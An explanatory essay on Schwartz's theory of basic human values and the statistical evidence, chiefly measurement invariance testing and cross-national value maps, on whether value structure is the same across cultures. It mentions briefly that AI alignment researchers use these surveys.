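# Do human values have the same structure across cultures? The evidence from value surveys and its use in AI alignment

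## What do researchers mean by a value, and what could be the same everywhere?

In psychology, values are the broad goals that people treat as guides in their lives, such as security, independence, pleasure or the welfare of others. Since the late 1980s, researchers have surveyed people in dozens of countries about these goals to find out whether anything about human values holds across cultures. Much of this work is based on a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, calls it the most widely used account of values in the discipline. AI researchers have recently adopted the theory and its questionnaires to describe the people AI systems should serve. How useful they are for this purpose depends on what different populations have in common. Saying that populations have "the same values" can mean several things,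 and each requires different evidence.

### Values, attitudes, norms and choices

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or other social entity". Security and independence fit this definition, but thirst and a liking for blue ties do not.

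A value's importance is relative. A person may care about both pleasure and politeness, and she is characterised by how much she cares about each compared with her other values. Psychologists call this ordering her value priorities. It matters because most actions promote some values and hinder others. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and concern for others but leaves less room for pleasure, novelty and independence. People seldom weigh their values consciously. According to Schwartz (2022), they tend to notice them only when a decision brings two cherished values into conflict.

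An attitude is narrower than a value. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. Attitudes can be negative, while people mostly state values as things they are for. People often justify an attitude by a value. For example, many people who favour wider access to abortion appeal to freedom, and many who oppose it appeal to the sanctity of life. But knowing someone's attitude does not settle which value lies behind it.

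Norms are rules about what particular people should do in particular circumstances. *Values* (Williams and Albert, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who must not show favouritism in grading. That rule may draw on the values of equality, honesty and humanitarian concern, and equality also supports quite different rules between husband and wife or between brothers. The line between norms and values is not always sharp. "Be honest" has the form of a norm, but people can't apply it until they know what counts as honest in the case at hand.

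A preference between two concrete options is even further from being a value. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's survey measure asks people to choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech, and classifies them as "materialists" or "postmaterialists" based on their choices. Schwartz objects that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who picks free speech may prize openness, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Choices also depend on circumstances. He cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who found that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changed how many people counted as materialists. When unemployment was high, the jobs item produced more materialists. The change in wording seems unlikely to have changed people's guiding goals.

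### The Schwartz circle

The definition does not specify which values exist. Schwartz derives them from three requirements that he thinks every human population faces: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating with one another, and keeping groups functioning and surviving. To meet these requirements together, people must be able to talk about them, so they express them as named goals. He traces conformity, for instance, to the need for smooth interaction and group survival, because a group will break up if its members never restrain harmful impulses. Self-direction comes from a biological need for mastery and the need for some autonomy in dealing with others.

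Schwartz derived ten values in this way. They form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it, so the last value is next to the first.

| Broad region | Value | Central goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Biological needs, group survival |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | All three |
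| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break social norms | Coordination, group survival |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Group survival |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group survival |
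| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Coordination, group survival |
| Between self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological needs |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological needs |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Biological needs, coordination |

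The derivation gives a reason to expect these ten values everywhere, but it does not show that they are found everywhere, and it involves judgment calls. Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which covers goals such as inner harmony and finding meaning in life. He doubted that it follows from the three requirements, and so doubted that every culture recognises it. In his account, universalism emerges once people meet outsiders, see that groups depend on each other and realise that natural resources are scarce, so a small isolated group might have little use for it. Starting from human needs also does not have to lead to ten values. Steinert describes a rival theory by Valdiney Gouveia and colleagues, who start from needs for survival and for thriving and arrive at six basic values.

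Schwartz's more distinctive idea is that acting on one value can help or hinder the pursuit of others. Psychologists call these relations between values the value structure. Pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping people in need, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs discourages the search for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity support each other because both lead a person to behave in ways that those close to her approve of. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying authority, which satisfies both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity.

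The circle places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Its four regions are called higher-order values, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. Opposing values conflict when a person tries to pursue both in a single act. A person can still want both adventure and safety, and Schwartz notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

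Researchers can divide the circle into as many values as is convenient. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) compare the value circle to the colour circle, where each shade blends into the next and one can draw the boundaries in many places. Researchers who want a coarse picture use the four regions, and most earlier studies use the ten values. The 2012 revision has 19 values. It splits universalism into three (concern for all people, nature and tolerance) and self-direction, power, security, conformity and benevolence into two each. It also adds humility and "face", which means protecting one's public image.

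Splitting a broad value such as security into narrower ones can reveal differences that a single score would hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued a stable and orderly society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, while people who valued their personal safety were not. However many values the theory distinguishes, it specifies only their order around the circle, not the distances between them.

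### From answers to values

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles in their lives. Respondents with little schooling found this hard, so he and his colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes a person by what matters to them, and respondents say how much that person is like themselves. For example, a woman who cares about having new ideas and doing things her own way represents self-direction, and a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things represents power. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the format assumes people who have never put their own values into words can still recognise them in someone else.

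The six possible answers run from "not like me at all", which Schwartz and Cieciuch score as 1, to "very much like me", which they score as 6. The third answer, "a little like me", scores 3. The scale deliberately has two answers for dissimilarity and four for similarity. People tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so most answers fall on the similar side, and the questionnaire needs finer distinctions there. The midpoint of the scale, 3.5, is not neutral, because someone who answers 3 is already claiming some resemblance.

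The PVQ comes in versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and the longest has three items for each of the 19 values. Researchers can't directly observe how much security matters to a person, so they need several items to infer it, much as a teacher infers a pupil's skill at arithmetic from a page of sums. The pupil may get any one sum wrong through carelessness or because it is oddly worded, but a pupil who gets most of them right probably has the skill. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a latent variable, which they can't observe but estimate from what several answers have in common.

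The other tool is correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how two things vary together across people. It is positive when people who score above average on one tend to score above average on the other, negative when they tend to score below average on the other, and near zero when there is neither tendency. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with hedonism and universalism. If the circle is right, such correlations should fall steadily in both directions around it, from the value with the most positive correlation to the one with the most negative correlation on the far side. Hanel and colleagues compare the resulting curve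 to a sine wave.

If the circle is right, neighbouring values should correlate positively across respondents, and opposite ones negatively or at least much less positively. Schwartz's theory is about conflict within an act, but a survey compares people, so this test assumes that people who keep facing the same conflicts develop lasting priorities that reflect them. Some respondents also find nearly every portrait a bit like themselves, which raises their scores even on opposing values such as stimulation and security. Researchers therefore often subtract each person's average answer from all of their answers, a step called centring, and work with the relative priorities that remain.

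### Four ways to be "the same"

The claim that human values are the same across cultures may mean that all populations recognise the same values. Researchers test this by checking whether people in each place distinguish between the goals on the list, such as tradition and conformity, and whether they hold important goals that the list omits. People who recognise the same value can still associate it with quite different things. Hanel and colleagues point out that people who endorse equality may be thinking of treating children alike, equal pay for women and men, or ending racism.

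A stronger claim is that the values relate to each other in the same way everywhere, so that the circle always has the same order. The evidence for this comes from correlations within each population rather than from average scores, so two societies can share a value structure and still have very different priorities. Suppose everyone in a country raised their stimulation score by a point and a half and lowered their security score by the same amount. People there might now rate adventure above safety on average, where they used to do the reverse. Setting aside people who reach the ends of the scale, none of the correlations would change, because a correlation depends on how far each person's scores are from the average of their own population.

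Whether populations rank the values similarly is a separate question. To answer it, researchers order the values by average importance within each population and compare the orders. This avoids comparing countries' scores directly, but the rankings still depend on how the items are worded. If a translator makes the security portrait a little milder, more people will say it resembles them, and security will rise in the national ranking even though nobody's priorities have changed.

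The strongest claim is that a given score reflects the same strength of value everywhere. Suppose the average answers in one country are 5.0 for security, 4.5 for benevolence and 3.0 for stimulation, and in another they are 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0. The rankings are identical, and the correlations between the values may be too. People in the second country may care less about all three values, or they may care just as much but be less willing to say that a person described in the survey is like them. The averages alone cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers therefore test for measurement invariance, which means checking whether people in the two countries who hold a value equally strongly would give the same answers to the items that measure it.

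## How can one tell whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two populations?

Statisticians begin by writing down how they think an answer comes about. Take a survey item that describes a person who wants to live in safe surroundings. In the standard measurement model, the number a respondent chooses depends on three things:

answer = intercept + loading × latent value + error

The latent value is how much security matters to the respondent. Nobody can observe it, so it has no natural unit, and its zero is an arbitrary reference point, like zero degrees Celsius. The loading is how much the answer rises when the latent value rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer one would expect from someone whose latent value is zero. The error covers everything else that affects this one answer, such as a misread word. If errors average out to zero across a population, a simpler equation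 holds for a whole country:

average answer = intercept + loading × average latent value

An item works the same way in two countries if it has the same intercept and loading in both. The review *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) stresses that invariance makes the countries' scores comparable, but the scores may still be very different.

### What unequal intercepts and loadings do

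Suppose that in country A the safety item has an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8, and the average latent value is 1.0. The average answer is then 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.8. In country B the loading is the same but the intercept is 3.4, perhaps because the translation is milder. People in B care less about security, with an average latent value of 0.7, but their average answer is higher, at 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 3.96. Someone comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that people in B care more about security. With A's intercept, B's average would have been 3.56.

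If B's loading is also halved to 0.4 and its intercept stays at 3.4, B's average drops to 3.68, below A's. The ranking is now right, but only because the error from the loading happens to offset the error from the intercept. The gap between the countries is still half what it would be if the item worked in B as it does in A.

Unequal loadings also distort how a value appears to relate to other variables. Suppose the latent value rises by 0.5 with every ten years of age in both countries. Answers then rise by 0.4 every ten years in A but by only 0.2 in B, and a researcher who compares the two slopes will conclude that age matters half as much in B. Unequal intercepts don't cause this mistake, because an intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer within a country.

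An item can also measure different values in different populations. A portrait of someone who keeps up family customs might express tradition in one country and conformity in another, leaving no common quantity to compare. Researchers therefore distinguish several levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. Leitgöb and colleagues describe which comparisons each level allows.

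| Level | What is equal in every population | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, and the loadings | How strongly the latent variable goes with other things, in the original units |
| Scalar | The above, and the intercepts | The above, and average latent values |
| Strict | The above, and the spread of the errors | The same as with scalar invariance |

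Most applied studies test no further than scalar invariance, which is a condition for comparing quantities between countries. Checking whether the correlations within each country follow the order of the Schwartz circle is less demanding, because the items have to express the intended values but their loadings don't have to be equal across countries. Unequal quality of measurement can still make the order harder to see, since a value that the items measure badly will correlate weakly with all the others.

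### Why researchers need several items

In practice a researcher sees only the averages, 3.8 and 3.96. She can't tell from a single item whether the higher average reflects a higher intercept or a stronger value, but she can with several items.

Suppose three security items each have an intercept of 3.0 and a loading of 0.8 in country A. In country B, only the first item differs, with an intercept of 3.4. If the average latent value in B is 0.7, the item averages there are 3.96, 3.56 and 3.56. A researcher who assumed that the items worked as they do in A would estimate the average latent value as 1.2 from the first item and 0.7 from the other two. Because these estimates conflict, at least one item must work differently in B.

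But if all three items have the higher intercept, B averages 3.96 on each of them. A latent value of 1.2 then fits B's averages perfectly with A's intercepts. The items pass the test, and the researcher concludes that people in B care more about security than people in A, when in fact they care less. An invariance test can detect bias that differs between items, but not bias that shifts them all together.

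The latent variable has no natural unit, so researchers have to fix its scale before they can estimate the model. *How to Obtain Comparable Measures for Cross-National Comparisons*, a nontechnical review of the methods, describes a common solution, which is to set the loading of one "anchor" item to 1 in every country. This works only if the anchor behaves the same way everywhere. The same goes for intercepts. If the researcher chooses the faulty first item as her anchor, B's latent average comes out as 1.2, and the two sound items appear to have intercepts that are 0.4 too low. *Measurement Invariance Testing Using Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Alignment Optimization* (Luong, 2024) notes that researchers can rarely justify their choice of anchor.

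### Testing for invariance step by step

The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers specify in advance which items belong to which latent variable, which is why the analysis is called "confirmatory", and then check how well that model fits the data. Fit means that the model reproduces the averages and covariances in the data (McNeish and Wolf, 2023, *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs*). A covariance describes how two items vary together, like a correlation, but in the items' own units.

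Researchers first check whether the model fits in each country separately. *Can We Compare Solidarity Across Europe?*, which tests a set of questions about concern for other people, requires loadings above about 0.30 and correlations below 1 between latent variables. If two latent variables correlate perfectly, respondents aren't distinguishing between them. Luong uses existing simulations to set a minimum sample size of 400 people per group, but only as a starting point.

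The researchers then fit three models to all the countries at once:

1. In the configural model, the same items belong to the same latent variables everywhere, but each country has its own loadings and intercepts. If this model fits badly, the test ends here.
2. In the metric model, the loadings must be equal across countries.
3. In the scalar model, the intercepts must be equal as well.

Each added restriction makes the fit worse, if only because of chance differences between samples, so researchers reject a restriction only if the fit gets much worse. The solidarity study tested nine questions in 34 European countries and found that they reached metric invariance. Researchers could therefore compare across countries how solidarity relates to, say, political preferences, but this test gave them no basis for ranking the countries by how much solidarity people feel.

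Researchers originally decided how much worse a fit to accept by using the chi-square test, which checks whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. In the large samples of international surveys, the test rejects models over trivial differences. Sokolov (2019) describes simulations by Rutkowski and Svetina with 10 to 20 groups, in which the test often rejected invariance in data generated to be fully invariant. Most researchers therefore rely on fit indices, which measure the size of the misfit. The three in common use are CFI (comparative fit index), RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) and SRMR (standardised root mean square residual).

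Researchers judge the configural model by the values of its fit indices, and the later steps by how much those values change. *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007) gives the most common limits for the change, which apply to samples of more than 300 per group.

| Index | What it measures | Usual standard for the configural model | Chen's limit, metric step | Chen's limit, scalar step |
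|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which all items are unrelated (1 is best) | Above .95, or at least .90 | Falls by .01 | Falls by .01 |
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the complexity of the model (0 is best) | Below .06, or at least .08 | Rises by .015 | Rises by .015 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies (0 is best) | Below .08 | Rises by .03 | Rises by .01 |

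The CFI is the main criterion, and either of the other two can support it. Suppose the CFI is .960 for the configural model, .955 for the metric model and .930 for the scalar model. By Chen's rule, the metric step passes because the CFI falls by only .005, and the scalar step fails because it falls by a further .025.

### Why the cut-offs are conventions

The result of the test depends on which rule is used. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) proposes a limit of .002 for the fall in CFI, under which the metric step in the example fails too. Rutkowski and Svetina would allow a fall of .02 at the metric step when there are 10 or 20 groups, but they arrived at .004 when they used an estimation method designed for ordered answer categories. Reports of Chen's rule also differ. The limit of .01 for the SRMR at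 the scalar step makes sense, because Chen found that this index reacts less to unequal intercepts than to unequal loadings, yet both Sokolov and the solidarity study give the limit as .03.

All of these numbers come from simulations in which researchers generate artificial data with a known amount of non-invariance and see how the indices respond. Chen simulated two groups, whereas an international survey may cover 50 or more. Sokolov ran 81 scenarios with 10 to 50 groups and found that the CFI could usually separate full invariance from severe violations, but sometimes missed mild ones. The number of groups, the type of violation and other flaws in the model jointly affected the indices, so he recommends using even his own cut-offs with great caution. McNeish, in *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, replaces universal cut-offs with ones derived from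 a new simulation for each study, based on that study's model and data.

The choice of criterion seems to matter in practice. Putnick and Bornstein's review, *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (2016), found that studies reporting fit indices tended to achieve higher levels of invariance than those relying on chi-square alone. This may be because the indices are less strict, or because researchers turn to them when chi-square rejects invariance.

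A cut-off also doesn't directly measure how wrong a comparison would be. In the example with countries A and B, a shift of 0.4 in one intercept reversed the ranking on that item because the countries were close together. If B's latent average had been 0.1, the same shift would have left B well below A. Leitgöb and colleagues describe measures that estimate how far non-invariance moves the answers to an item. These measures better help survey users judge whether the bias is large enough to change their conclusion, which is mostly what they want to know.

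### Methods that tolerate some differences

Full scalar invariance is rare in surveys of many countries. *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (Marsh et al., 2016) calls it "an unachievable ideal". Statisticians have developed several ways to compare countries without it, and each depends on an assumption about the pattern of the remaining measurement differences.

The oldest method is partial invariance. Researchers find the items that work differently, let each country have its own loadings or intercepts for those items, and keep the others equal across countries. By the usual standard, two equal items are enough. In the example with one faulty item, B's first item would get its own intercept, and the other two would give B's correct latent average of 0.7. The method doesn't help with a value that has only two items, as most values in the 21-item PVQ do, because neither could be allowed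 to differ.

Simulation studies have produced conflicting results on how well partial invariance works. Leitgöb and colleagues cite two studies that found it insufficient and a more recent one, by Pokropek and colleagues, in which it worked well under a range of conditions. Luong points out that if only two of a scale's items are comparable, it isn't clear that they still measure what the whole scale was meant to measure, and simulations can't settle this. Luong also warns that the correction applies only to the estimated latent averages, so a simple average of the raw answers still includes the faulty item.

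In Bayesian approximate invariance, researchers let every loading and intercept vary between countries, but specify in advance that the differences are small and centre on zero. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, cite simulations in which variances of 0.01 or 0.05 did not harm the conclusions. With a variance of 0.01, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. With 0.05, the range widens to about 0.44, so the intercept shift of 0.4 in the example would fall within the expected range. The choice of variance therefore matters, but Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulations haven't established which value to use.

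This method suits data with many small differences that cancel out. If there is a single large difference, the method pulls it towards the average and distorts the estimates for the sound items. The looser standard can also change the result considerably. When Cieciuch and colleagues reanalysed answers from eight countries to a 19-value questionnaire, all 19 values passed the approximate test for scalar invariance, while only 10 had passed the exact test on the same answers.

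The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, assumes that most items work the same way in every country and that a few may work very differently. It starts from the configural model and finds the latent averages and variances that minimize the total penalty for differences between countries' loadings and intercepts. The penalty for each difference is roughly the square root of its size, so one difference of 0.4 adds about 0.63 to the total, while four differences of 0.1 add about 1.26. The method therefore tends to produce solutions with a few large differences rather than many moderate ones.

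This works if the simplest explanation is also the true one. Suppose instead that two of the three security items have the higher intercept in B, so that B averages 3.96, 3.96 and 3.56. B's true latent average is 0.7, and two items are faulty. But a latent average of 1.2 with one faulty item fits the data just as well with fewer discrepancies, so alignment will select that explanation and wrongly rank B above A. A researcher looking for partial invariance could easily make the same mistake.

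A common rule of thumb is to trust the alignment method when no more than 20 to 25% of the loadings and intercepts differ, and to check the results with a simulation when more do. Leitgöb and colleagues point out that the percentage alone isn't decisive. The method has worked when half of the loadings and intercepts differed, and its success depends on whether a simpler but false explanation is available.

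Items may also work the same way within a cluster of countries, such as those that share a region or religion, but differently between clusters. The alignment and Bayesian methods would then tend to treat the largest cluster as the norm and the rest as outliers. Newer techniques are designed to find the clusters instead. If they succeed, researchers can compare countries within a cluster but not between clusters.

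### Why items work differently

A failed test may show which item is at fault, but not what is wrong with it. Leitgöb and colleagues say researchers still know little about what causes these problems, though experiments and follow-up interviews have identified several causes.

Translation can change what a questionnaire measures. Ideally, two translators work independently, agree on a version with a reviewer, and then test it on people from the target population. But even a correct translation can bring different things to mind in different countries. Katharina Meitinger studied questions about national pride in five countries and found metric but not scalar invariance. She then asked respondents online what they had been thinking of when they answered. One item asked about pride in the country's social security system. Many Mexicans took it to be about public safety and commented on how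 much violence there was, while Americans mostly thought of pensions and Spaniards of health care. In a similar study of six countries, people in Canada and the United States associated "civil disobedience" with violence, and people in the other four did not.

The format of a survey can matter as much as its wording. In experiments, changing the number of answer options from five to seven or eleven broke metric and scalar invariance. So did asking two things in one question, which is one reason the newest PVQ uses a single sentence for each portrait. Another experiment compared ways of taking the survey. It found scalar invariance among those in which people fill in the questionnaire themselves, but not between those and ones with an interviewer. If one country uses interviewers and another uses an online form, a difference in their results may have nothing to do with culture.

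Sampling can produce the same confusion. If older people read an item differently from younger people, samples of different ages will seem to show a difference between countries. In the eight-country data that Cieciuch and colleagues used, the average age was about 42 in Finland and under 20 in New Zealand. Some critics also point to the arithmetic of scales with a lowest and a highest answer, which has nothing to do with how people understand the questions.

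Response styles, which are habits of using a scale in a certain way whatever the question, can also vary between cultures. A tendency to choose extreme answers raises the loadings, because the same difference in values produces a larger difference in answers. A tendency to agree, or to give the answer that seems socially desirable, raises the intercepts.

The tendency to agree is a particular problem for value surveys, because a respondent who has it will rate herself a little like every portrait in the PVQ. If this tendency is more common in one country, it can raise scores on all the security items there by about the same amount, and an invariance test can't detect that kind of bias. Centring each person's answers removes whatever is common to all of them, which includes much of this effect but also any real difference in how much people care about values overall.

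## Do values form the same circle in every population studied?

Ten values form 45 pairs, so a test of the Schwartz circle starts from 45 correlations in each population. Researchers usually turn these correlations into a map, because a circle is hard to see in a table of numbers.

### From correlations to a map

Researchers draw the map using multidimensional scaling. Each value is a point, and values with higher correlations should lie closer together. A computer program starts with an initial arrangement, compares the distances with the correlations and moves the points until the two agree as well as possible. In the common "ordinal" version, only the ranking of the correlations matters. If security correlates at .5 with conformity, .2 with power and −.3 with stimulation, then conformity should be the nearest of the three to security and stimulation the farthest. Ten values rarely fit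 perfectly on a flat map, and the program reports the remaining disagreement as a number called stress.

Such a map has no north. Turning it or flipping it over leaves all the distances unchanged, so two countries with the same value structure can produce maps that look quite different. Researchers deal with this by Procrustes rotation, named after the bandit in Greek myth who made his guests fit his bed. They turn, flip and resize one map until it lies as close as possible to a target map. They can then compare the positions of the values along the horizontal and vertical dimensions separately, using a measure called Tucker's phi:

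phi = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is a value's coordinate on the group's map, y is its coordinate on the target map, and each sum runs over all the values. Suppose four values have the vertical coordinates 2, 1, −1 and −2 on the target. If a group's map swaps the middle two, its coordinates are 2, −1, 1 and −2, and phi is 6/10, or .60. The usual rule of thumb is that the maps match on a dimension if phi is above .90 and don't match if it is below .85.

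Phi ignores some differences between maps, so a map squashed from top to bottom can still pass. For example, a group with the coordinates 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 gets a perfect phi of 1, although its map is only half as tall as the target.

### The first maps

Schwartz published the first large test, with data from 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992). When he averaged the results of 36 samples, the values lay around the circle in the order he had predicted, except that tradition was behind conformity, farther from the centre, instead of beside it. He revised the theory to match.

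An average hides what is peculiar to one culture, so separate maps are more informative. By 1994, Schwartz had data on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. For each sample, he mapped the 56 items of his first questionnaire, such as "wealth" and "social justice", and drew boundaries around the items that belonged to each value. He then counted the swaps between neighbouring values needed to produce the theoretical order. Ten samples needed none, and the median was 1.7. Only one sample, of teachers in Taiwan, needed so many that its order was no closer to the theory than a random one might be.

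Schwartz concluded that the exact order of all ten values is not universal. The two broad oppositions were much more consistent. Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94.

These maps were also a check on whether the list of values was complete. In 19 samples, local researchers added goals that they thought the questionnaire had missed. Nearly all the additions fell in the regions the theory predicted, such as chastity in the tradition region and cleverness in the achievement region. The exception was a group of four items about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students. Spirituality, the possible eleventh value, formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples, so Schwartz left it out.

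Drawing boundaries on a map involves judgment, and the mapping technique may itself favour the theory. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) cites earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling tends to produce circles, so the circular shape alone is weak evidence. But this tendency doesn't explain why the values fall in a similar order in Brazil, Finland and Japan, when ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 ways, not counting rotations and mirror images.

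### Separating chance from culture

Some values will fall out of order by chance. Many of the early samples had about 200 people, and in samples of that size, two values that are truly uncorrelated will show a correlation between about −.14 and .14 in 95 cases out of 100. That is enough variation to make neighbouring values change places. Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, examined 88 samples from 40 countries and found that about 16% of the single items in an average sample fell outside their expected region. Schwartz attributes about two-thirds of the shifts between neighbouring regions to statistical error.

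Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, studied one sample of students and one of teachers from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well, and chance explained some, but not all, of the deviations from it. Student samples fit the theory better than teacher samples, and Western samples fit better than non-Western ones. The contrast between some of the values was also sharper in more developed countries, a pattern that random error would not produce.

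Students and teachers are not representative of a country's population. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011), in *The structural organization of human values*, used representative national samples from the first three rounds of the European Social Survey, 71 samples from 32 countries. They concluded that the data supported the circle across countries and over time within countries, with fewer deviations in more developed societies.

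An earlier paper with the same main title, by Bilsky and Janik (2008), lists the result for each of the 71 samples. In 42 of them, all ten values had their own region and appeared in the theoretical order. Most deviations in the rest were small, such as hedonism mixing with stimulation. Deviations recurred from one round to the next in the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary and Portugal. In Portugal, security was on the wrong side of tradition and conformity in all three rounds, each with more than 1,300 respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Bilsky and Janik suggest that the cause could be a poor adaptation of the questionnaire or something specific to the culture.

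Their procedure favored the theory because they started every point at its theoretical position, and a scaling program can produce different final maps depending on where the points start. They argue that a researcher with a hypothesis should want to see the map that bears on it most directly, even if another map has slightly lower stress. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the data are compatible with the circle, but a weaker test of whether the circle is the best description of the data.

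### A stricter test and a larger one

Steinmetz and colleagues used an equation instead of maps. They gathered 318 correlation tables from 65 countries, covering 251,239 people and including European Social Survey samples. In their model, the correlation between two values falls steadily as the angle between them on the circle increases to 180 degrees. They let the angles between neighbouring values vary because the theory specifies only the order. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar correlations and fitted the model to each cluster.

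Three clusters, containing 151 of the tables, fit the circle well, although in two of them self-direction was out of place, between hedonism and stimulation. Two clusters, containing 79 tables, clearly did not fit. In both, the ten values formed just two blocs, one combining openness to change with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence. One of these clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. The other was mixed but included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa.

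Region alone doesn't explain the failures, because Eastern European samples from other surveys fell into a cluster that matched the circle much more closely. The researchers suspect a combination of culture, questionnaire, survey method and age. They also used observed scores, so differences in how well the items measured each value may have blurred some patterns.

The largest test of the 19-value version is by Schwartz and Cieciuch, who used the 57-item PVQ. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Some countries contributed several groups, such as Jewish and Arab Israelis. Schwartz and Cieciuch first drew one map for all the groups, giving each the same weight, and found all 19 values in the theoretical order. They then rotated each group's map towards this combined map. Tucker's phi therefore measured how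 closely a group resembled the average of the 49, which matched the theory.

All 49 groups matched the target on the horizontal dimension (average phi .964), and 40 matched on the vertical one (average phi .930). Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed on the vertical dimension, with a phi below .85. Costa Rica, Indonesia, South Korea, Turkey and Arab Israelis were among the groups that narrowly missed the .90 standard. When Schwartz and Cieciuch merged the 19 values into the original ten, 48 groups matched horizontally and 38 vertically, and the Philippines failed on both dimensions.

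The horizontal dimension of the target map separates openness to change and self-enhancement, on the right, from conservation and self-transcendence, on the left. These are the two blocs that Steinmetz and colleagues found in their failed clusters. The vertical dimension separates the values within each bloc, with openness to change and self-transcendence at the top and self-enhancement and conservation at the bottom. Most of the differences between populations are in this vertical contrast.

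### A circle or an ellipse?

Schwartz describes conservation and self-transcendence as having a social focus, because they govern how people relate to others, and openness to change and self-enhancement as having a person focus. He calls the vertical contrast growth versus protection. Growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) express a wish to expand beyond oneself, while protection values (conservation and self-enhancement) express a wish to avoid anxiety and threat.

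Strack and Dobewall (2012) argue in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* that earlier researchers played down how much the second contrast depends on development. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz had written that the circle fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Yet in their data, growth and protection values opposed each other more strongly the more developed a country was. The correlation between these values within a country correlated at −.85 with the country's development.

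Strack and Dobewall measured how important each contrast was in absolute terms by dividing the variation in people's answers to the 21 items into parts. They used 98 samples from 33 countries in the first four rounds of the European Social Survey. One part of the variation came from a tendency to give similar answers to every item, one from the contrast between social and person focus, and one from the contrast between growth and protection. The rest was specific to single items.

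The contrast between growth and protection accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008. It was below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The average item in a 21-item questionnaire accounts for 4.8% of the variation, so in most of these samples the contrast explained less variation than one average item. The share it explained correlated at .76 with an index of development that combined national income, broadband access and three other indicators. But the contrast between social and person focus accounted for at least 10% of the variation in every sample.

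If growth and protection values move closer together, the circle becomes an ellipse. The values stay in the same order around it, which is all the theory requires. This may be why Bilsky and Janik found nearly the predicted order in Ukraine while Strack and Dobewall found almost no vertical contrast there. But as the ellipse flattens, the order depends on smaller differences between correlations, and if it becomes a line, the circular order disappears. The European evidence suggests that a few countries come close to this.

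*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) extended the comparison to 104 countries. The researchers combined 376 samples from ten survey datasets, which used three questionnaires between them, and calculated the correlations between the four higher-order values in each sample. The table shows the ranges of these correlations, based on centred scores.

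| Pair of higher-order values | Position on the circle | Correlation across samples | In richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −.86 to −.45 | No clear difference |
| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | Opposite | −.76 to −.26 | No clear difference |
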